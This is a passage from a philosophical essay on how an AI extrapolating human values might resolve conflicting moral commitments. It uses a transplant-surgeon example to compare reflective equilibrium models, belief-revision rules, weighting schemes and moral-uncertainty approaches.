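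A designer who distrusts both the numbers and the arguments might use Makinson's procedure with a core that is immune to revision. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his *Screened Revision* (1997), the reasoner first decides on a priori grounds whether to revise at all in response to a new claim, then makes any revision in a way that protects the a priori material.

If a designer puts n and "if n, then not k" in the protected core, the AI will reject even an ingenious argument for k, and it will repair the transplant set by giving up either s or "if s, then k". This will appeal to anyone who worries about an AI arguing itself into killing people. But if the designer had protected s and "if s, then k" instead, the same procedure would have required the killing, and if she had protected all four sentences, no repair would have been possible. A core that nobody can revise also protects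 its designer's mistakes. John Rawls, by contrast, treated even his convictions against religious intolerance and racial discrimination as only "provisional fixed points".

### Values with a suspicious origin

Another approach is to examine how people came to hold a commitment. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it had no tendency to favour moral truth.

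Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use arguments of this kind against the reluctance to kill one person to save several. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider pushing a man off a footbridge than when they consider diverting a trolley. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could kill by pushing for millions of years, whereas nobody could kill with a trolley until recently, and he thinks that difference has no moral significance. If he is right, n loses its support, s remains, and the surgeon ought to kill. The transplant case does not fit his explanation neatly, because surgeons have transplanted organs only since the twentieth century, but people have been cutting one another open with blades for much longer.

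The main reply is that such arguments may discredit too much. Concern for other people's lives and keeping promises also have an evolutionary history. Joyce holds that the whole capacity for moral judgement evolved because it fostered cooperation. An AI that discarded every value with such a history would give up s, n and c together, leaving the woman with no moral principles. The AI could not then look for better ones, because any judgement about how to replace them would be equally suspect.

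More selective debunking arguments are safer, but an AI may not keep them selective. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribal instincts, and later uses the same reasoning against the importance of friends and family. They think it may be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn a very large part of what we believe. They also note that a debunking argument can change the relative weight of values without removing any.

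Dale and Saad also point out that if an AI is supposed to follow people's idealised preferences, those preferences may determine how much a value's evolutionary origins matter. Some people would want to give up a value once they learned where it came from. Others would say they love their children and do not care why. An AI that imposed the debunking argument on the second group would be correcting them by a standard they reject.

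### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers would combine several of these considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reflective equilibrium, which Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her *considered judgements*, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that fit and explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and continues until her principles and judgements are consistent.

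In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person mostly tidies up the opinions she began with. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields, and any of her judgements may change. The wide version resembles an extrapolation in which someone learns more and considers all the arguments.

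But the method does not determine which of her commitments the woman should revise. She could reach an equilibrium by qualifying s, qualifying n or accepting that there are moral dilemmas. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Fanselow quotes, complains that the method renames the problem without solving it. Rawls accepted that a person might reach different equilibria depending on where she starts and how her reflection proceeds.

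Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accommodate most criticisms within the method. For example, if psychologists show that the order in which people see cases biases their judgements, a person can add this finding to her background theories and correct for it. Singer finds the method "close to vacuous" for this reason. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this criticism but replies that the method still excludes some views, such as the view that one class of judgements has authority before reflection begins.

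Fanselow tries to answer Appiah by adding a rule for revision. He imagines a man who weighed 200 pounds last week and believes he has since lost weight by dieting. His reliable scale now reads 205. The man could resolve the conflict by denying that 205 is greater than 200, but this would be absurd because so many of his other beliefs depend on arithmetic. He should instead doubt that he kept to his diet.

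On Fanselow's *contributionist* account, a person who finds a conflict between two beliefs keeps the one that contributes more to the coherence of her beliefs as a whole. Coherence includes consistency, *connectedness* (the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs) and *comprehensiveness* (the range of further questions the beliefs can settle). The dogmatist can therefore no longer keep a favourite belief just because she feels strongly about it. People revise their beliefs only when they find an inconsistency, so the account doesn't tell them to exchange their values for the most coherent set imaginable, which might be bizarre.

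In the transplant set, the conditionals are fairly safe because they are tied to much else that the woman believes about medicine and duty. Fanselow allows her to accept a moral dilemma if her other beliefs support it well enough, for instance if she thinks that the surgeon should feel guilty whatever she does. Otherwise the choice is between s and n and depends on the rest of her opinions. An epidemiologist who relies on s when she thinks about vaccines, triage and budgets would have to rebuild much of her outlook without it. A defence lawyer might depend just as heavily on n, so the two could start with the same five sentences and reach opposite verdicts.

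Fanselow admits that he has no complete measure of coherence, but he rejects simply adding up scores for its elements. In his example, a set of beliefs that scores 1 for consistency, 0.9 for comprehensiveness and 0.01 for connectedness has a higher total than one that scores 1, 0.45 and 0.45, yet the second seems more coherent.

A more serious worry is that a bad value can be central. In a society with castes, beliefs about caste may determine whom a woman marries, what work she does and whom she eats with, while her sympathy for a neighbour of lower caste determines very little. If the two conflict, the rule seems to favour her beliefs about caste, unless other beliefs, such as that everyone suffers in the same way, connect her sympathy to much else that she thinks. Fanselow denies that reflective equilibrium merely protects the status quo, but whether it does so for this woman depends on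 how many such connections she has.

Fanselow also requires the method to take account of a person's earlier beliefs, unless it has already ruled them out. Otherwise, someone could irrationally give up a good belief to save a bad one, and the bad belief would look justified because her remaining beliefs no longer conflicted. An AI extrapolating a person's values would therefore need a record of what she used to value as well as what she values today.

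### A model with adjustable weights

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. It separates a person's *commitments* from her *theory*, a consistent set of principles meant to systematise them. The valid arguments between sentences are fixed in advance. Each combination of commitments and theory receives a score:

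Z = p·A + q·S + r·F

The weights p, q and r add up to 1, and the three measures have a maximum of 1:

- Account (A) is 1 − x². To find x, add a penalty of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence of the theory on which the person has no view. Then divide by the number of questions in the topic.
- Systematicity (S) is 1 − y², where y is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. A theory with a single principle scores 1.
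- Faithfulness (F) is 1 − z², where z is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of questions.

A version of the transplant set shows the effect of the weights. It treats the two conditionals as fixed arguments and leaves out promises for now. Besides accepting s and n, the woman judges that the surgeon has no duty to kill the patient (not k), ought to treat five crash victims before one (t), and ought to give a scarce drug to five patients who need a little of it rather than to one who needs it all (u). She therefore has a view on all five questions, s, n, k, t and u. The principle s implies k, t and u, while n implies "not k".

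One possible theory is s alone. It has a single principle, so S is 1, but she has to reverse both n and "not k", which makes F equal to 1 − (2/5)², or 0.84. The other serious candidate consists of n, t and u. With this theory she reverses only s, so F is 0.96, but it needs three principles to imply five sentences, which lowers S to 0.84. She could also adopt the theory of n, t and u and keep s as a commitment, even though the two contradict each other.

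| What she does | A | S | F | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | Z with weights 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps s, gives up n and "not k" | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | **0.984** | 0.944 | 0.904 |
| Keeps n, gives up s | 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.908 | **0.970** | 0.960 |
| Keeps everything | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.898 | 0.962 | **0.972** |

The bold figures are the highest that any combination of theory and commitments can reach with those weights. When systematicity counts for most, the woman becomes a utilitarian and concludes that the surgeon ought to kill. When account and faithfulness count for more, she keeps the ban on killing. When faithfulness outweighs account, she keeps her contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues would not accept that result as a reflective equilibrium, because they require the commitments and the theory to be jointly consistent.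 The weights 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 come from their own illustrations.

The model can also drop commitments that have nothing to do with a conflict. If we add promise-keeping to the example and use weights of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the best combination drops promise-keeping along with n and "not k", because keeping it would require a second principle. All four repairs of the transplant set kept promise-keeping. In simulations by Beisbart and colleagues, the best states also typically drop commitments with few connections to the others.

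The model can find principles that a person never considered. In one example, someone starts with four commitments, two of which conflict. Three of the four follow from a single principle that she does not yet hold. In the best state, she adopts the principle, accepts its other consequences and drops the fourth commitment.

The model searches for a good state by alternating between two steps. It chooses the theory that scores highest given the present commitments, then the commitments that score highest given that theory. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this always ends at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything. Every step that changes the theory or the commitments raises the score, so the process can't return to an earlier combination. Since there are only finitely many combinations, it must eventually stop.

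A fixed point may not have the best possible score, because each step changes only half of the combination. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the best possible score. In another 500 with random weights, 88% did. Even a perfect search would find only the state that scores best under the weights someone had chosen. The proof guarantees that the woman will stop reflecting, but it doesn't show whether she should end up a utilitarian.

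Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether to fix the weights as part of the method, let them vary with the topic, or leave them to each person. They acknowledge that the last option could make the results seem arbitrary. They also suggest adjusting the weights until the model gives plausible results, but this would not help an AI with the transplant case, where people disagree about which result is plausible.

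Whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as critics often object, also depends on the weights. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel ran the model on 11,250 set-ups and compared it with two deliberately conservative procedures. One only reorganises the initial commitments around a minimal set of axioms. The other leaves them alone unless they are inconsistent, and then drops one at random. The model did better than these procedures with some weights and worse with others. It generally did well when account and systematicity had heavy weights, but in the transplant example a heavy weight on systematicity also removes the ban on killing.

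### Weighing values instead of discarding them

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes keeping each of a person's values unless their other values oppose it. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes how an AI could turn one person's contradictory values into a single goal. Armstrong thinks that earlier attempts aimed for too much elegance and either ignored large parts of what people value or analysed a tiny part in great depth. He wants a merely *adequate* result, one that is not disastrous by the person's current values and gives any strong value a strong influence unless the others firmly oppose it.

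His example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI estimates the weight of each value from the person's behaviour, including guilt about eating too much. It also estimates how far each value *endorses* various rewards, such as the pleasure of bacon. It multiplies each reward by the weight and the endorsement, adds up the results and pursues the highest total, which probably means allowing some bacon.

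People also have values about their values, such as "short-term wishes matter less", and these can raise or lower the weights of other values. A value can cancel a reward without reversing it. If someone says she isn't worried about her weight, that may remove the reward for slimness, but it doesn't add a reward for being fat.

Some weights are missing because the person has never considered the question. In Armstrong's example, the person would oppose liposuction if someone introduced it with "lazy people can cheat by..." and favour it after "efficient people can optimise by...". The AI would estimate her average opinion across futures in which she thinks it over without undue influence. Armstrong admits that defining those futures is a critical unsolved problem. The average may also be an opinion she would not hold in any of those futures, if she would end up either strongly for liposuction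 or indifferent to it.

The surgeon can't compromise as the bacon lover can. Suppose that s has a weight of 0.6 and n a weight of 0.8. If s adds one unit of reward for each life saved, the operation saves four lives on balance and earns 2.4, which outweighs the 0.8 for not killing. If s gives a single unit for doing what saves the most lives, the operation earns only 0.6, which is less than 0.8. Armstrong leaves aside how to put different rewards on a common scale, but here the patient's life depends on that choice. Also, someone who says "never kill an innocent person" doesn't mean that saving enough lives would justify it, yet on the first scale enough lives can always outweigh the rule.

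Armstrong notes other values that are hard to handle this way. Some people would rather have a theory that is entirely utilitarian than one that is 99.99% utilitarian. Others object on principle to being told what they value, and would reject whatever the AI calculated. He allows people's values to influence the method, but warns that the more weight an AI gives to philosophical consistency, the greater the risk of losing something important.

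The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would keep closer to people's present values. LessWrong's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* reports his objection that an inconsistent person could have many different extrapolations, with no easy way to choose or combine them. Goertzel (2010), *Coherent aggregated volition*, therefore proposes working from what people actually want and looking for a result that is logically consistent and can be stated compactly. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he later explained in a proposal of that name that he meant blending people's values into something new, not averaging them.

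This avoids having to predict an idealised person, but it still requires a choice between s and n, since the woman's actual values contain both. Compactness, like systematicity, favours the principle that explains more of her judgements, while fidelity to her actual values may favour the other. Goertzel would use an optimisation algorithm to search for a solution, but someone still has to decide how much weight each aim gets.

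### What people do when their beliefs conflict

An AI could instead copy the way people revise their beliefs. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this. Participants read a general rule, such as that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and a fact, such as that a certain person is worried. They then learned something that conflicted with what the rule and the fact implied. Harder problems included two rules.

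In the first experiment, 62 people each explained nine such conflicts. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% implied that a rule was wrong or had exceptions, and 17% implied that a fact was wrong. A typical explanation was that some people have ways of coping with worry. In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations of this kind from a supposedly trustworthy source and described how they would change their beliefs. Of the classified revisions, 86% were of the broader type, and most of these changed a rule.

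Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions "non-minimal" because a rule carries more information than a single fact. They point out that standard theories of base revision treat giving up the rule and giving up the fact as equally small changes. The second experiment also steered people towards revising the rules, since the explanations they received described exceptions to them.

The third experiment gives clearer evidence that people change more than they need to. It replaced each rule with several statements about particular people or things, so that participants could revise one statement and leave the others. Of the classified revisions by 60 participants, 67% still changed more statements than consistency required. People made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one would have been enough, and 3.81 in the most complex, where two would have been enough.

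Those problems concerned everyday matters such as economics, physics and psychology. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied a moral principle instead in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). In two experiments, they gave participants a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people think it wrong to do what would produce the best outcome. This judgement conflicted with a utilitarian principle that the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted several hours.

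Both sets of experiments suggest that the woman would revise s. She would probably add an exception for killing, or become less sure of s, and keep her judgement about the patient. This is relevant evidence for an AI that tries to predict what she would conclude, although a few hours in an experiment are a poor guide to years of reflection.

How people revise their beliefs in experiments is weaker evidence about what someone ought to conclude. Someone who changes four statements where two would do may have understood why the rule failed, and so seen that it fails in other cases too. Or she may have given up two true beliefs for no reason. Since the number of changes is the same either way, we would have to know whether the explanation behind them was a good one. For a moral principle, that means knowing whether the exception is justified. If a similar experiment had been run on slavery in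 1750, participants might have kept their judgements about particular cases just as reliably, and revised the principle that all people are equal.

Extrapolation is also supposed to improve on how people reason now. An AI that copied every habit it observed would copy the effect that the order of cases has on people's judgments, which even professional philosophers do not escape. To copy only the good habits, it would need a standard for telling them apart from the bad ones, and the experiments do not provide one. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend that AI systems imitate human revision so that they can model their users accurately. A system built for that purpose should also predict its users' mistakes, but an extrapolation is meant to leave them out.

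## Is the choice of what to give up itself a value judgement?

If the woman with the transplant set gives up s, she will conclude that the surgeon must spare the healthy patient. If she gives up n, she will conclude that the surgeon must kill him. Each rule in the previous section chose between s and n with the help of something a designer had to supply, such as a set of weights or a protected core. The following argument suggests that this is unavoidable:

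1. An inconsistent set of commitments has several consistent repairs.
2. The demand for consistency rules out the whole set but doesn't favour any one repair.
3. Formal conditions on rational revision don't single out a repair either.
4. So anything that does single one out treats some commitments as more important than others.
5. When the commitments are values, treating one as more important than another is a value judgement.

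Step 4 is too strong, because a coin toss can pick out a repair without ranking anything. But anyone who used a coin toss to decide whether the surgeon kills would need a reason to find that acceptable. The reason would presumably be that neither value matters more, which is also a judgement about values.

Some repairs need no value judgement. If the patient's tissue turns out not to match, the woman should give up "if s, then k" because it is false. The argument applies only to conflicts that remain after factual errors are corrected.

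### What does consistency require?

*Normative requirements*, by the philosopher John Broome (1999), argues that a major part of rationality consists in following requirements that differ from ordinary reasons. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* explains the difference with an example. Suppose you want to kill your aunt, and cyanide is the best way to do it. If wanting an end means that you ought to take the means, then you ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Broome's requirement is "you ought, if you want to kill your aunt, to give her cyanide", where "ought" covers the whole conditional, so it doesn't follow that you ought to give her cyanide, even if you do want to kill her.

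Philosophers call this kind of requirement *wide-scope*. In a *narrow-scope* requirement, "ought" covers only the second half of the conditional. Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers* that a person can satisfy a wide-scope requirement either by making the first half of the conditional false or by making the second half true. You can therefore comply by no longer wanting to kill your aunt.

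Consistency is naturally understood in the same way. The woman ought not to hold s, n and the two conditionals together, and she can comply by giving up any of the four. Narrow-scope requirements would not help her choose, because they would require her to believe a contradiction. Since she accepts s and "if s, then k", she would have to accept k, and since she accepts n and "if n, then not k", she would also have to accept "not k".

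### The job applicant

The conditions that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson placed on belief change are compatible with every way of selecting among repairs, but further conditions might narrow the choice. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more, for people who revise their beliefs repeatedly. Roughly, one of them requires that if you learn something and then learn something else that implies it, you end up with the same beliefs as if you had learned only the second thing.

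Hunter (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for the Deployment of Logic-Based Models of Reasoning*, shows how much these conditions leave open. In his example, an AI system processing applications for an engineering job learns that an applicant belongs to a disadvantaged group with priority for interviews, and then that he is a registered engineer. A second system reports that his school was not properly accredited, so the first stops believing that he is an engineer. Should it still believe that he belongs to the group, which might matter for other jobs?

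Two methods of revision satisfy all the conditions but can give different answers. Both rank the possible situations by plausibility, and the system believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones. Among the situations that fit the new information, *natural revision* moves only the most plausible to the top. *Lexicographic revision* moves all of them ahead of every situation that doesn't fit.

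The result also depends on the initial ranking. Suppose the system begins by presuming that anyone who applies is an engineer, and it has no initial belief about the group.

- With natural revision, learning about the group moves up only the situation in which the applicant is both a member and an engineer. The situations in which he isn't an engineer remain tied at the bottom. When the system learns that he isn't one, it no longer has any opinion about whether he belongs to the group.
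- With lexicographic revision, learning about the group also moves "member but not an engineer" above "neither". The system therefore still believes that he is a member.

Without the initial presumption, natural revision would have kept the belief too.

Hunter criticises the loss of this information on Kantian, utilitarian and virtue-ethical grounds. On the Kantian view, the applicant disclosed his membership because he wanted the employer to consider it, so ignoring it fails to treat him as an end in himself. But Hunter doesn't think natural revision is always wrong. When a scientific theory or an old social attitude has been discredited, we may want to disregard what we once learned from it. Researchers usually respond to such problems by adding more conditions, but he doubts that these can guarantee good behaviour everywhere. He recommends asking people who know the setting how much past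 information should count, then testing the system on real cases.

Group membership is a matter of fact, so the example shows only that a choice between formally acceptable methods can have moral consequences. An engineer could reject natural revision here on purely factual grounds, because a school's accreditation has no bearing on whether the applicant belongs to the group. Someone could choose between s and n on such grounds only if there are moral facts.

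### Rules for choosing between rules

The woman may have her own views about how to settle conflicts. Suppose she accepts both of these rules:

- Firm verdicts on cases outrank theories.
- Impartial principles outrank gut reactions.

Both are respectable, and for most of her life they need not conflict. But her verdict that killing the patient would be wrong is both firm and a gut reaction, while s is both a theory and an impartial principle. She should give up s if firm verdicts outrank theories, but if impartial principles outrank gut reactions, she should keep s and give up n, assuming she has no other grounds for n.

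She now needs a further rule to choose between these two. "Trust whichever rule has served you better in the past" is not neutral, because to apply it she must decide which of her past decisions were good. She could judge them by her verdicts on each case or by impartial principles, but which of those to trust is the question she was trying to settle. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on the matter using the best procedure.

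She may also wonder why a value about other values should take precedence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. Most of us side with the wish. But both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the one about the other should take precedence.

The example may persuade us mainly because Harriet's desire is cruel. Suppose a man spontaneously pities beggars but wishes he didn't, because he believes the weak deserve to suffer. Few people would want an AI to remove his pity, even though his higher-level attitude opposes it. We side with Harriet's wish and the man's pity because we value kindness, whichever level it appears on.

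In practice the regress is short, because few people have opinions about rules for choosing between rules. It then leaves the conflict unresolved.

### Could her own values settle it?

An AI could look for a method that the person would approve of after using it. Yudkowsky partly means this when he says that CEV should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The procedure would determine whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before determining what kind of AI he wants. It could also rewrite or replace itself. Ideally, it would reach a fixed point, where the method people would choose is the one already in use.

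Carlsmith objects that it is too easy for a method to win the approval of people who have followed it. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this may regard the book as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live. Her approval afterwards doesn't settle which description is correct.

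The woman with the transplant set has the same problem. If she starts by trusting firm verdicts, she gives up s and later believes that trusting her verdicts kept her from a monstrous conclusion. If she starts by trusting impartial principles, she becomes a utilitarian and is glad to have overcome a prejudice. Both methods are fixed points, but they disagree about whether to kill the patient.

Yudkowsky admits that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", since asking what procedure humanity wants already requires a procedure for finding out. The programmers choose this starting point. Different satisfactory starting points may all lead to essentially the same result, or they may lead to different results, each best by its own standard. A working CEV might compare the possible results to see whether one stands out. If none does, he is content as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live".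 He adds that a bird chirping in the programmers' window might affect the future just as much as their choice.

Unlike the bird, however, the programmers have to justify their influence. "Nice" is also an evaluative standard, though a modest one that most people could accept. Yudkowsky's better defence is that programmers can look for advice they would want their opponents to follow. He imagines terrorists clever enough to build a safe AI and cautious enough to fear that their own morality is mistaken, asks what advice he would give them, and resolves to follow it himself. He thinks he and the terrorists would advise each other not to trust their present opinions, to extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and to include everyone in the world.

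This test stops a programmer from simply writing in his own favourite principles. It relies on a commitment to fairness, as Yudkowsky recognises, because it appeals only to programmers who don't want to take over the world and who doubt their own wisdom. It also leaves the transplant case open, because someone who trusts verdicts on cases could offer that rule to his opponents as sincerely as a utilitarian could offer hers.

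Stuart Armstrong, who proposed weighing a person's values instead of discarding them, would let those values change how the weighing is done. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a basic method estimates how strongly the person endorses alternative methods, then combines them accordingly. Armstrong acknowledges that this doesn't fully replace the basic method, which still estimates the endorsements. He doubts that this matters much, since few people have strong intuitions about how to resolve disagreements between methods. He suspects that those who do mostly want a particular value to win. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, his later plan sorts a person's preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. This builds in the precedence of higher-level values, so it might remove the man's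 pity for beggars.

Carlsmith adds that idealisation has no natural stopping point. If someone proposes that your values are whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, you can ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

The most promising reply is that the answers may converge, so that beyond some point it no longer matters how many copies there are or how long they think. Carlsmith notes that there may be broad agreement even without full convergence. Few idealised versions of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Many useful words also have vague boundaries. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes. This reply works well for much of what the woman values, since nearly any reasonable way of extrapolating her would keep her belief in promises. It doesn't guarantee agreement about the surgeon,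 where two reasonable starting points may lead to opposite results.

### Can an AI avoid the choice?

An AI could avoid choosing a repair by accepting only what follows from all of them. It would keep the commitment to promises and "s or n", and leave k undecided. This requires no ranking, but someone still has to decide which repairs to include, and in particular whether to include the one that accepts a moral dilemma.

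The AI also needs a policy for cases where the repairs disagree, and doing nothing is not neutral between n and s. If the AI does nothing, the five patients die. Someone who holds n can accept this, but someone who holds s thinks it is the worse of the two outcomes.

Yudkowsky accepts a bias of this kind. He wants it to be easier for people's wishes to stop CEV from acting than to make it act. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

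The usual defence of such caution is that many actions are irreversible, whereas we can often correct a failure to act. Caution is a sensible policy for an AI with great power and uncertain instructions, and people with very different values could agree to it. But this defence doesn't fit the hospital case, where five deaths from inaction are as irreversible as one death from surgery.

Another possibility is to treat the repairs as rival moral theories and give each a probability, as philosophers do when they discuss how to act under moral uncertainty. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.3 to the repair that keeps s and 0.7 to the repair that keeps n. If s is right, the operation saves four lives on balance, which contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in its favour. If n is right, the killing is wrong, and the AI has to say how wrong:

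- If it is as bad as losing one life, it counts for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 against the operation, and the surgeon should go ahead.
- If it is as bad as losing two lives, it counts for 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 against, and she should not.

Neither repair contains this exchange rate. An AI could avoid needing one by acting on the more probable repair, but it would then ignore the other even when the stakes were enormous. Some philosophers prefer an imaginary parliament in which delegates for each theory debate and vote. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify the best rules for such a parliament without making substantive value judgements.

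The probabilities are also hard to interpret. If there is a moral truth, 0.7 can be the chance that n is part of it. If there is none, 0.7 presumably measures how attached the woman is to n. A dogmatist could then make her favourite belief prevail by holding it stubbornly enough.

Defenders of weighting can reply that ignoring the weights is no more neutral than using them, because choosing one repair outright amounts to giving it a weight of 1. They can also have the AI try many exchange rates and probabilities and act only on the conclusions that hold for most of them, which would make it less sensitive to any single number. In the transplant case, though, small changes in the numbers reverse the verdict, so the AI would again have to rely on some default.

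### Handing the choice back

The AI could explain the possible repairs to the woman and let her choose. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) argues that practical decisions require this, particularly when values conflict. Even if two values can't be measured in a common unit, people can have reasons to think one matters more in a given situation. Queloz calls such conclusions judgements of importance.

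An AI can help prepare for the choice. The model Kaleido lists the values that bear on a situation and scores their relevance. The score mostly reflects how likely another language model, GPT-4, was to mention that value for that situation. Queloz allows that a better system might predict which values people would consider relevant, but argues that it still could not settle what is most important to the person who has to act. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting, for example, is partly discovering who she is, which nobody else can do for her.

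Queloz also considers someone who resolves always to do what the AI recommends. He replies that she would still have to decide how to act, and whether to do so now or later. This shows that she can't avoid all decisions, but she might still leave the most important question to the AI. His point about self-discovery is more convincing, at least for choices about her own life.

People who would hand the choice back to the woman can accept that repairing values involves value judgements, but they want her to make those judgements herself. Carlsmith similarly thinks that your idealised self has authority over your values only if you choose to give it that authority, and that at some point you have to decide what kind of person to be.

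But designers make value judgements even when they leave the decision to someone else. They decide which repairs the woman sees, in what order and in what words. Order and wording can both change people's answers, as in the trolley experiment and Armstrong's liposuction example. Designers also decide whom to ask. The woman's choice about the surgeon would affect six patients, who might reasonably want a say.

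Yudkowsky acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He rejects an AI that simply grants each individual's wish, because its rules about how those wishes interact would be fixed forever. He also worries that infants may not yet have any wish to grow into human adults. He would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. A defender of animals might object that this leaves chimpanzees' interests to the goodwill of others, and Yudkowsky can answer only that some group has to come first and that this group can later correct the programmers' mistake.

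He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might prevent a catastrophe, but might also block moral progress. He suggests that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified to see the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

### If there are moral facts

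Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If they are right, at least one of the conflicting commitments s and n is false. The regress of rules then ends in a fact about which commitments are true, and the best repair keeps the true ones.

The AI would still have to find out which they are. In a 2023 essay on why people who reject realism might still do moral philosophy, Carlsmith says that philosophers usually treat intuitions about cases as imperfect evidence and look for principles that fit them, much as a scientist fits a curve to data. Some give more weight to simple principles and others to fitting every intuition. A realist AI would also have to decide how much weight to give each, and that choice could determine whether it gives up s or n.

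Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we use whatever standards of reasoning work in physics and mathematics, where we can check the results. This appeals more to realists than to anti-realists, who think ethics has no truths to discover and so have no reason to apply standards meant for discovering them. But even realists can't confirm that the standards carry over, because we can test a simple moral principle's predictions only against the intuitions in dispute, not by experiment.

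Realists can fairly reply that needing judgement to find a fact doesn't make the fact a matter of judgement. A doctor uses judgement to read a scan, but the patient either has a tumour or doesn't. Similarly, a value judgement in favour of n could be correct. This answers the charge that every repair is arbitrary, but it doesn't give designers a neutral method, because two teams of realists could sincerely build AIs that reach opposite conclusions about the surgeon.

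Yudkowsky hopes to avoid taking sides by extrapolating people's own moral thinking, including their arguments about morality. He knows no other way to find a grand unifying theory that everyone would eventually accept, if there is one. A moral realist may worry that the truth lies beyond anything people would come to accept. In that case CEV would miss it, but it is hard to see how human programmers could have written it into the AI either.

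### Does she have to give anything up?

All of this assumes that the woman ought to make her values consistent, which Queloz questions. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If that is so, an AI can correct errors in its training data by looking for the account in which everything fits together, much as a detective exposes lying witnesses. Queloz thinks this may work for geography but not for ethics.

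His reasons come from value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, such as liberty and equality or honesty and kindness, which often conflict, and that no common measure or general rule of priority resolves the conflicts. If so, Queloz argues, the truths about these values may not form a consistent whole. Two conflicting beliefs about values may both be true, unlike two conflicting beliefs about geography, and the conflict shows that the person faces a hard choice. Pluralists can still be moral realists, because what is really valuable might itself be disorderly.

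Queloz adds that the value a person gives up still matters to them after the choice. They regret the loss, and may apologise or make amends. He therefore criticises researchers who extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency, since the filtering may remove real features of morality.

By contrast, the psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Queloz quotes, thinks we must make our values clear and consistent before putting them into machines, and he recommends utilitarianism as a unified system for weighing them. A utilitarian can explain regret as a useful habit that doesn't always indicate a real loss. But if Olle Häggström is right that people might have to give up some of their most central values to make them coherent, Greene's approach could lead to a serious loss.

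Queloz's description of the conflicts suggests a compromise. He writes that *in light of* one value a person ought to do something, and *in light of* another she ought not to. "In light of s, the surgeon ought to kill" and "in light of n, she ought not to kill" can both be true without contradiction, so an AI using classical logic could record both without repairing either. It would contradict itself only if it dropped the qualifications and recorded k and "not k". A pluralist who insists that both unqualified sentences are true needs a paraconsistent logic.

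Qualified sentences don't tell the surgeon what to do, however. Carlsmith's essay is helpful here because he asks why anyone who rejects realism should bother with consistency. He considers three claims:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
- Someone may buy such a suit even if the same money, given to charity, would save a child far away.
- The two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally.

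Each claim seems plausible, but they can't all be true. A realist concludes that one is false. An anti-realist, who denies that there are independent moral truths, might accept the inconsistency and keep buying suits.

Some anti-realists say that they simply like their values to be consistent. Carlsmith finds this too weak, because a taste for consistency would be one preference among many, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh a child's life, or even a strong attachment to one of the three claims. He is also unconvinced by money-pump arguments, because someone who removes a cycle from her preferences has to give up a preference she really had, and saving a dollar may not make up for that.

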